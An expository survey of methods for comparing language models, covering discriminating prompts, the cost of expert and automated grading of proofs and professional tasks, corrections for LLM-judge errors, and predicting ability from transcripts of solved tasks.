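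A filter that uses only the text of a prompt avoids running the models under comparison. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts*, described such a filter for Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They had Llama-3-70B check more than a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt gets one point for each criterion it meets and counts as hard if it scores 6 or 7. For example, "hello" scores 0, and a request for a home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce that specifies the precise amount of each nutrient scores 6.

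Filtering for hard prompts can reveal differences between models that don't show up on everyday requests. About 20% of the prompts counted as hard. The small model Llama-3-8B did about as well as an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general, but it ranked considerably lower on the hard ones.

However, the score describes the kind of request a prompt makes, not how likely a given model is to succeed. One prompt with a score of 6 asks for the integral of exp(−x²) over the whole number line. Deriving the answer, √π, is a standard textbook exercise, so this prompt would hardly separate today's leading models. A text filter can shrink the pool to a fifth of its size, but the evaluator still has to run both models on the remaining prompts.

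A better filter would directly predict an item's discrimination, meaning how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The evidence on whether language models can do this comes from tests for people. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. Trials with real students had already measured each question's discrimination. The researchers asked 42 language models to predict it from the passage, the question and the correct answer, using four versions of the instructions.

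The predictions were almost useless. Among questions for students at the same level, their median rank correlation with the true values was 0.012, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best of the 168 combinations of model and instructions reached 0.172. Giving three of the models some example questions with their true values brought their predictions closer to the right scale but did not reliably improve the ranking within a level.

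Chen and colleagues then had the models answer the questions and treated each combination of model and instructions as a student. A question counted as discriminating if the combinations that did well on the other questions tended to get it right. This raised the correlation to 0.231, which is still weak. The increase suggests that models' answers contain information about discrimination that their judgments of the questions lack. Language models might be better at predicting what separates other language models, but the study did not test that.

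### Unsolved problems and question templates

Screening for failures is a more direct way to find hard prompts. MathArena, a platform for testing language models on mathematics, did this in August 2025 with problems from that year's major high-school competitions. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's developers selected very difficult problems and ran the leading models of the time on them. The 12 problems that no model solved became a benchmark called Apex. Those that some models solved and at least one failed went into the Apex Shortlist, which has 48 problems. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model from the Korean company SKT, reports that the earlier models scored roughly 50% on the Shortlist.

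The Shortlist could separate models immediately. With only two models, MathArena's rule would have kept exactly the discordant items. Apex, like Humanity's Last Exam, was mainly useful for testing later models, and even then its 12 problems can show only large improvements. If an older model solves none of them in a single run, a newer one has to solve at least six for the exact test to reach significance.

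Later models have improved enough to make such a large gain plausible. Average performance across all of MathArena's benchmarks rose from 45% to 84% in the year before the May 2026 paper, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. However, MathArena stops running older models on new benchmarks and estimates their missing scores with an IRT method. These estimates are enough for a rough overall ranking, but evaluators looking for discriminating prompts also need to know which problems the older models would have solved, and the estimates don't show this.

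A fixed set of competition problems also runs out, whereas a program can generate new questions indefinitely from a template, such as an arithmetic problem with the names and numbers left blank. *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) describes a way to find templates that a model reliably fails, rather than single questions it happened to get wrong.

QuickScope keeps a small set of candidate templates and estimates a failure rate for each, with a confidence interval. In each round it generates new questions from the template with the highest observed failure rate and, among the rest, the one whose interval has the highest upper end. It also keeps adding templates, some at random and others because they resemble templates that have looked hard so far. When the lower end of a template's interval passes a chosen threshold, QuickScope certifies the template as hard and uses the remaining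 budget on others. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a sensible threshold is 75%, the failure rate of guessing. A penalty for similarity to certified templates keeps the search from returning many versions of the same weakness.

In tests on several benchmarks, QuickScope found hard templates with fewer questions than standard search methods and produced fewer false alarms. Lundy and colleagues designed it to find the weaknesses of one model, but users can define what the search should maximize. To look for templates that separate an older and a newer model, an evaluator could give both models each question and record 1 if only the newer model is right, 0 if only the older one is, and 0.5 otherwise. The average for a template would approach (1 + p_new − p_old) / 2, where p_new and p_old are the rates at which the two models solve it. A template that the newer model solves 90%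 of the time and the older one 30% would average 0.8, and one that both solve half the time would average 0.5.

Certifying a template takes many questions. Suppose a template averages 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7, which corresponds to a 40-point advantage. Certifying one such template with 95% confidence takes about 150 questions by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random error. If the evaluator tests 1,000 templates and wants at most a 5% chance of any false certification, each certification takes about 500 questions. Adaptive search saves money mainly by abandoning unpromising templates early.

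### Running costs, languages and uneven strengths

All these searches except the text filter need answers from models, and a search for disagreement needs answers from both models being compared. Running the models costs little for short questions, but for long tasks it can cost more than grading their answers. In the comparison of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, grading was automatic, but the two models used about 8 million tokens for every issue that only the newer one solved.

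Items that separate models in one language may also fail to do so in another. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied a set of school mathematics problems translated into 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven. They fitted IRT formulas separately to each language version, using just over 100 models on each benchmark. The difficulty estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.48 between languages on the mathematics problems. The discrimination estimates had a correlation of only about 0.10 on both benchmarks. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so noise does not explain the disagreement between languages.

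Dhar and colleagues chose the most informative half of the MMLU items in one language and used them to rank models in another. When they chose items with a formula that used only difficulty, the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking on all the items. When the formula also included discrimination, the correlation fell to 0.78. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the largest models. An evaluator comparing models in Swahili, the language least like the others in this study, should still test the items in Swahili.

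Searching for disagreement can also find differences that have little to do with ability. In a study of how items can favour particular models, Luo, Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. The versions' totals differed by only four correct answers, but one was about 30 percentage points better on questions where the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better where it was C. A search for questions that only one model answers correctly would return many of these, and how the two models compared on them would depend on how often each letter was correct.

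Such preferences can greatly affect rankings. Luo, Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each of 1,348 models gained or lost from the distribution of correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard. Two models' totals differed by 14 out of 5,761, but removing this estimated effect moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions. The distribution mattered more when the evaluator scored the models' choice of letter than when the evaluator scored the text of the options. An evaluator can therefore try the options in several orders and check that the newer model still does better before counting a multiple-choice item as discriminating.

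## What it costs to grade hard answers and how grading is automated

Grading a multiple-choice answer costs almost nothing, but grading a research proof or a legal memo takes an expert. As prompts get harder, fewer people can judge the answers, each answer takes them longer, and they agree less often.

### Expert hours in GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering, to turn their own work into test tasks. The published set has 220 tasks, which take a professional an average of about seven hours each. A model has to produce work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An expert from the same occupation then compares it with a human professional's work, without knowing which is which.

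Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 expert hours, roughly a full working year. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, which costs $86 at the median wages for these occupations. At that hourly rate, 2,000 hours cost about $95,000, though experienced professionals usually charge more than the median.

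An evaluator who only wants tasks that separate two models can compare the models' work directly, once per task. If 7% of tasks separate them, as in the imaginary test of 500 prompts, finding one takes about 14 comparisons, or 14 expert hours. If the experts are all new to their tasks, it takes 26 hours.

A single expert's verdict is also not very reliable. Experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. If every comparison has one correct verdict and experts make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92% of the time. Using three experts for every task would raise the time needed for one find to about 43 hours.

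Agreement was lower for stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. Part of the difference comes from chance agreement. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only one time in eight, and two graders who picked winners at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. For two strong models of similar quality, chance agreement would be closer to 50%. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better than the professional's in 23% of their ratings.

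### Refereeing proofs in First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. In February 2026, the organizers released a first batch of ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them, but did not grade the results. OpenAI published its attempts, saying in one statement that five were probably correct and in another that six were. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. In the organizers' own trials, models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think had confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts who read the proofs found only two correct.

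It was also unclear how much of the work the models did themselves. The rules did not allow human mathematical input, but Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.

For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves and had experts grade every solution. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the process:

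1. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had already solved, with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each proof.
2. The organizers gave each AI system the ten problems and 24 hours, with no human help.
3. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each solution to two or three of the 30 referees.
4. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An editorial board then settled on one verdict.

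A solution passed if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major errors, the organizers asked referees whether they would trust another specialist to make the correction without checking it again.

Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call a language model many times and combine or check its output. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem.

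| System | Main model | Problems passed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions, because OpenAI's service returned errors on one problem. Technical faults also corrupted part of the Momus run. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also at a disadvantage, because it was among the models that had failed all ten problems in the organizers' preliminary tests, while GPT-5.5 Pro was not included in those tests.

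The refereeing separated the three stronger systems very little. UCLA Moonshot cost 41 times as much to run as GPT-5.5 Pro alone and passed the same five problems. On the nine problems that both ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro answered, their results differed on two, both in ProofCouncil's favour (exact p-value 0.5).

The referees' reports show why grading takes specialists. The solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. On a geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was nearly identical to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem. In another solution, the same model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (with possible exceptions that have probability zero). The referees remarked that a non-specialist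 would have trouble finding this error.

Specialists did not always agree either. One solution relied on an unproved claim that its citations did not support. The referees thought the claim was probably true but hard to prove, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately in October 2026. Wrong answers could earn negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no proof. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none.

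The referees met for two days to grade up to 50 solutions. If all 30 worked both days, each solution took at least 1.2 days of a specialist's time. At $50 an hour, grading each solution cost about $480, while each of GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost $3.60 to produce.

GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and GPT-5.5 Pro solved five, but the problems also came from different sets. Even if the sets were equally hard, the difference would be far from significant (p = 0.65). A proper comparison would require running the older model on the new problems too, and specialists would then have to referee another ten solutions.

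### Short answers and marking schemes

Many benchmarks avoid these costs by asking for a short final answer, which a program compares with the answer key. The program has to recognize different forms of the same answer, and the grader errors in physics tests show that it can fail badly at this. Checking only the final answer also misses invalid arguments that happen to reach the correct result.

One of the second-batch problems asked systems to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro both correctly concluded that it does. The referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and rejected GPT-5.5 Pro's, a difference that grading only the final answers would have missed. On a yes-or-no question about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independent vectors), where a guess would be right half the time,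 three systems argued for the correct answer but none of them proved it.

A rubric, or marking scheme, lets graders assess more of the answer. An expert lists the steps or qualities that earn points, and other graders can apply the list to every model's answers. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues in which a strong model graded about as well as experts when it had both a reference solution and a marking scheme.

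Rubrics work poorly when a model finds an approach that the rubric's writer did not foresee. In the second batch, one problem asked for a set of objects whose number equals certain coefficients in algebra. The referees passed three solutions, each of which used a different set of objects from the others and from the human solution. A rubric that awarded points for the steps of the human solution could have failed all three.

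### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so nobody has to referee the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom graded the attempts at their 68 unsolved problems this way.

The grader starts from a trusted statement of the problem in Lean and accepts a submission only if it proves or disproves exactly that statement. It also checks that the submission has not redefined any term or added an axiom, since either could make the statement trivially true. Finally, it runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, on a different computer from the one the model used.

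People still have to check that each Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Existing collections supplied 50 of the 68 statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, reviewed the AI-written statements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain and says that Epoch AI is seeking further expert review. A mistake in a statement would make the item defective even if the proof check worked perfectly.

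Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, the proof in ordinary mathematical language was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's mathematical library did not yet contain. On a test that requires Lean proofs, a model that finds a correct argument but reaches its spending limit while formalizing it scores zero, so a difference between two models' scores may come from their skill at formalization.

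Automatic grading makes it easy to repeat an attempt. In extra runs with varying budgets and settings, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. In the benchmark itself, the older models had only one attempt per problem, which reveals little about how often they would solve it. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of six attempts at the problem that GPT-6 Astra always solved in six, the exact p-value for that problem would be 0.002. At $300 per attempt, those six attempts would cost up to $1,800 in computing and nothing in grading.

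### Solutions that are hard to find but easy to check

Some tasks have a generator-verifier gap, meaning a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a large number is an extreme case. In GDPval the gap is small, because an expert's first review takes about a quarter as long as doing the task.

*FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular pattern of symmetries. No known method can find such a polynomial, but a program can quickly check a candidate. When a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model must write an algorithm, and the program tests it on numbers that have no known solution and are too large for a brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in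 general.

Epoch AI did not use Lean for *FrontierMath* because, according to its announcement, Lean lacked the foundations of many subfields, some solutions might need concepts that Lean could not yet express, and models might exploit bugs in it. Later in 2026, Epoch AI adopted Lean for the 68-problem benchmark because most unsolved problems ask for a general proof rather than an object that a program can check.

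Each problem in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* needs its own checking program, which takes a lot of work to write and can contain mistakes. Epoch AI tests the programs on easier variants with known solutions, but in July 2026 it removed two problems because their programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

HorizonMath, another benchmark of unsolved problems, accepts some formulas if their value matches a reference number to high precision. A model could pass by writing down the number or by having the computer solve for it. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject such answers, which brings back the uncertainty that the numerical check was meant to avoid.

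These checks also cannot tell models apart on a problem that has no solution of the required form. A program can confirm that a polynomial has the right properties, but if no such polynomial exists, no answer can pass. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* have no solution of the required form.

The solvable problems separate models only briefly. Epoch AI removes each problem once somebody solves it, because a later model could look up the published solution. Epoch AI states that the benchmark will not produce a score for comparing models.

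### What tests with checkable answers leave out

Grading is cheapest when a program can do it, but a test made only of such tasks covers a biased sample of abilities. The first problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* came disproportionately from combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI found the most checkable problems. Epoch AI warns that AI may be unusually good at this kind of mathematics, in which case progress there would not carry over to other areas.

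GDPval shows that this restriction can change how two models compare. GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly, which a program can often check. Claude Opus 4.1 was better at layout and formatting, and the experts rated its work highest overall. A grader that checked only the numbers would probably have favoured GPT-5.

In First Proof's third batch, the referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Lean would not have detected this difference, because a formal proof does not need citations. Lean would also miss plagiarism. In the second batch, several solutions to one problem followed a published paper so closely that they reused its labels, often without citing it. The referees passed them because the mathematics was correct, but noted that a journal would probably have rejected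 one of them outright.

A task with one checkable answer also has to specify exactly what the model should do, so it cannot measure how well a model handles vague instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Models' success against the professionals also fell steadily as tasks took longer, and long work is expensive to review.

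### Language models as judges

A language model can grade work that no program can check. GDPval's automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

The grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, a problem for model comparisons that the average doesn't show. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that language models favour their own answers. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access, and it struggled with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade.

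Judges can do better on proofs when they have a correct solution to compare with. Grayzel tested five models as judges on 200 attempted proofs of problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and the attempt. Human experts had already scored the attempts from 0 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts on pass or fail. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

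| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The first three judges are too close to rank. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, and on the full set of 1,000 proofs it fell behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the two cheapest judges did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and cost a small fraction as much. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still better at ordering proofs by quality, which matters if the evaluator wants more than a pass-or-fail grade.

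The last row gives a baseline for these figures. A judge that failed every proof without reading it would still agree with the humans 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs were bad.

Cheap judges seem to depend heavily on a reference solution to grade accurately. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without one trailed the best models by about 10 points. No reference solution exists for a problem that nobody has solved.

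Combining judges changes the kind of errors they make. On all 1,000 proofs, Grayzel compared two rules for combining the three cheap models:

| Rule | Accepted proofs that humans also passed | Human-passed proofs that the rule accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least two judges pass the proof | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three pass it | 85.5% | 77.7% |

Even the stricter rule is wrong about one in seven of the proofs it accepts.

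Errors of this size can hide the difference between two models. The majority rule accepted 91% of good proofs and, by the same figures, about 16% of bad ones. Suppose a judge with these error rates grades the imaginary test of 500 prompts, and its errors are independent. It would report about 64 prompts that only the newer model solved, but only about 27 of those would be correct. Most of the rest would be prompts that both models solved, where the judge wrongly rejected the older model's answer. It would also report about 50 prompts that only the older model solved. The true counts are 35 and 15, so McNemar's statistic would fall from 8 to about 2, which is not significant.

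The judge is still useful for narrowing the search. If experts regraded those 114 apparent differences, they would find about 39 of the 50 real ones without reading the other 386 prompts.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert-graded sample

If the evaluator only needs each model's accuracy, experts can grade a sample and measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the standard correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. It uses four quantities:

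- θ (theta) is the share of the model's answers that are really correct.
- r is the share of its answers that the judge accepts.
- s is the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it accepts.
- α (alpha) is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

The accepted answers include some correct ones and some wrong ones, so r = sθ + α(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

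θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

Suppose a judge accepts 620 of a model's 1,000 answers, so r is 0.62. Experts grade a random 100 of them and find 60 correct and 40 wrong. The judge had accepted 54 of the 60 correct answers, so s is 0.9. It had also accepted 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so α is 0.2. The corrected accuracy is (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.60.

The experts' sample gives 60% on its own, so the judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

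[r(1 − r)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀] / (s − α)²

where M is the number of answers the judge graded, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the experts' sample. With M = 1,000, n₁ = 60 and n₀ = 40, the standard error is 5.4 points. The experts' 100 grades alone have a standard error of 4.9 points, so in this example the judge makes the estimate slightly worse. More machine grading would shrink only the first term.

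Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same data. It starts with the judge's acceptance rate on all 1,000 answers, 62%, and adds the average difference between the experts' and the judge's verdicts on the sample. The experts accepted 60 of the 100 sampled answers and the judge accepted 62, so the difference is −2 points and the estimate is again 60%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Without the judge, experts would have to grade about 150 answers to reach that precision.

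Choi and colleagues tested how often the standard correction saves expert work. They had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correction needed fewer human grades than direct grading for only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it did not help for any pair. These figures favor the correction because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and wrong answers to measure s and α.

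A judge with high accuracy can still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human grades as grading the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. Automated judging was most useful when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but an evaluator testing the newest model may not have a judge that is so much stronger.

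For the six useful pairs, the judge saved money once a human grade cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair. A first review of a GDPval task costs $86, so judges would be worth using there if they performed as well. But those tasks have no single correct option, so the judges would probably make more mistakes.

An evaluator comparing two models needs experts to grade a sample of answers from each, because the judge's error rates on the older model may not hold for the newer one if the newer model's mistakes are more convincing. In the example, suppose the newer model is also 60% accurate, but the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers instead of 20%. The judge would then accept 66% of its answers, and the formula with the old error rates would give an accuracy of about 66%. The newer model would appear to be six points better than the older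 one, even though the two are equally accurate.

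## Comparing models on prompts that both answer correctly

Both models solved 425 of the 500 prompts in the imaginary test, and McNemar's test doesn't count any of those 425. But the models may have solved them very differently: when asked to repair a program, one might find the fault at once while the other tries six wrong fixes first. If such differences reflect ability, an evaluator could compare the models without finding hard prompts or paying experts to grade the answers.

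### Predicting ability from correct answers

In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, Hamada, Yeon and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by checking whether transcripts of easy tasks could predict how well a model does on harder ones. A transcript is the full record of a model's work on a task, including its reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and its final answer.

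To simulate saturation, they grouped past models by the half-year of their release, usually eight to a group. The models from one half-year served as references, and the models from the next were the targets whose ability they tried to predict. They did this separately for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

1. They fitted an IRT formula to all the models' results, which put every model and item on one scale.
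2. They split the items according to the three strongest reference models. An item counted as saturated if all three solved it and as unsaturated if at least one failed.
3. They drew up to 100 saturated items of varied difficulty and kept only the transcripts that ended in a correct answer.
4. They measured each model's ability on the unsaturated items and compared it with the ability predicted from the transcripts.

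The prediction methods could use the measured abilities of the reference models but not those of the targets. The baseline assigned every target the average ability of the references, because it is impossible to tell which model is better from correct answers alone.

In pairwise judging, an LLM judge reads two correct transcripts of the same task and picks the one from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how to convert the judge's choices into a difference in ability:

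log((wins + 1) / (losses + 1)) = k × difference in ability

Here k measures how strongly the judge's choices follow ability on a given benchmark. Suppose k is 2.2 and the judge prefers a new model to a reference model in 29 of 38 comparisons. The left side is log(30/10), or about 1.1, and dividing by k puts the new model's estimated ability 0.5 units above the reference model's. The final prediction averages these estimates over reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge's choices follow ability closely.

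The other methods process one transcript at a time. A judge can score it from 1 to 10, an embedding model can turn it into a list of numbers, or a program can measure features such as its length and the number of hedging words and tool calls. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and measured ability) for the 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026.

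| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Text features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Scoring one transcript | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |

Pairwise judging had an error 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. It was also the only method to beat the baseline significantly in the main test, which penalizes confident mistakes as well as large errors. On squared error alone, embeddings and single scores also beat the baseline significantly, but they reduced the error by only about a quarter. Within single subjects, the advantage of pairwise judging was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

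The figure of 5.3 probably overstates the method's advantage. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between subjects, Hamada and colleagues estimated the error at 42% of the baseline's, or 2.4 times lower, with a wide interval of 20% to 93%. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than the average model of the previous half-year. A forecast that added the usual half-year of progress would be harder to beat.

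A mean squared error of 0.26 means a typical error of about 0.5 units, which is large compared with the difference most updates make. Two of the targets, Kimi K2.5 and its successor K2.6, differed by only 0.14 to 0.38 units, depending on the subject. The eight science targets from early 2026 all lay between 1.22 and 1.76, a range hardly wider than the typical error. Pairwise judging can therefore detect a large advance between generations, but these results don't show that it can separate successive versions. It might do better if the judge compared two new models directly, which Hamada and colleagues did not try.

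### What the judge responds to

Hamada and colleagues removed parts of the transcripts to find out which ones helped the judge. Pairwise judging became less accurate without the reasoning and the tool calls, which contained much of the useful information. Which section of the transcript the judge saw mattered less. In coding, the first, middle or last third was enough to beat the baseline, though in cybersecurity only the last third was.

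One of their examples shows that the judge's reasons can be shallow. GLM-5.2 and the much weaker gpt-oss-20b both answered a textbook quantum physics question correctly. GLM-5.2's transcript was three times as long and included a derivation, and the judge preferred it whichever transcript came first, praising its rigour. But the derivation gave the sum of the squares of +1 and −1 as 1 instead of 2, and the judge did not notice the mistake. When the judge scored the transcripts separately, it gave both a 6.

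The judge picked the stronger model here, but its reason would also favour a weak model that writes long explanations. Collecting more transcripts does not correct this kind of bias. Predictions for the mathematics targets of early 2026 got worse as Hamada and colleagues added items, with a final error of 0.57, compared with 0.41 for the baseline.

The method also loses much of its advantage when the items are easy for everyone. In the main analysis, weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" items, although the judge was never shown those failures. When Hamada and colleagues kept only items that every reference and target model had solved, the error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. In science it reached 118%, so using the judge was worse than using none. In coding it was still only 19%, perhaps because two models can write working programs in very different ways. Part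 of the change arose because the stricter rule also altered which items were used to measure ability.

### The first reasoning models

In mathematics, pairwise judging predicted the abilities of the eight target models from early 2025 badly, and did slightly worse than the baseline overall. Five of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reference models, from late 2024, were not reasoning models. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary target models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose predicted abilities were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low.

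The long reasoning may have confused the judge, so Hamada and colleagues also tried hiding it. The error on the reasoning models fell to 3.37, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the error was still far higher than on the ordinary models. The regression on text features did much worse, with an error of 578 over all eight targets. Its estimate of how length relates to ability probably came from transcripts far shorter than those of the reasoning models.

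Pairwise judging failed when a new kind of training changed how ability shows up in the text, and an evaluator would not know in advance that this had happened. High ability alone does not explain the failure, because across all the periods the error did not grow as targets got further ahead of the strongest reference model.

### Models that hide their reasoning

Outside evaluators usually cannot read the full reasoning of the leading closed models. Anthropic's documentation states that users only ever see a summary of the reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 omits even the summary by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also states that users see only summaries of the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini.

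Hamada and colleagues therefore repeated the coding test with all reasoning hidden. They added six closed models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, by varying amounts, and no other method was significantly better than the baseline.

This is encouraging for coding, where the commands and their results remain visible. But the judge can beat the baseline just by recognising that a leading model is better than an average earlier one, so this result does not show that it could tell Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7. The mathematics and science transcripts contained no tool calls, so hiding the reasoning leaves only the final answer, which may be a few lines long. For those subjects, the method may be more useful to a developer, which has the full reasoning of its own models, than to an outside evaluator.

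### Describing differences in words

Model diffing also compares two models' outputs on the same prompts, but it describes how the models differ instead of estimating their ability. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user requests. A language model listed the differences within each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar differences. The same language model then summed up each group in a sentence, for example that one model gives shorter answers.

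They then checked each description on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, a judge decided which answer showed the behaviour more, or that neither did. The judge was not told which model the description named. A description's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour, and its accuracy is the share of those on which the judge picked the model the description named.

One comparison was between the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. The stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style. The preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, and typeset equations in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%.

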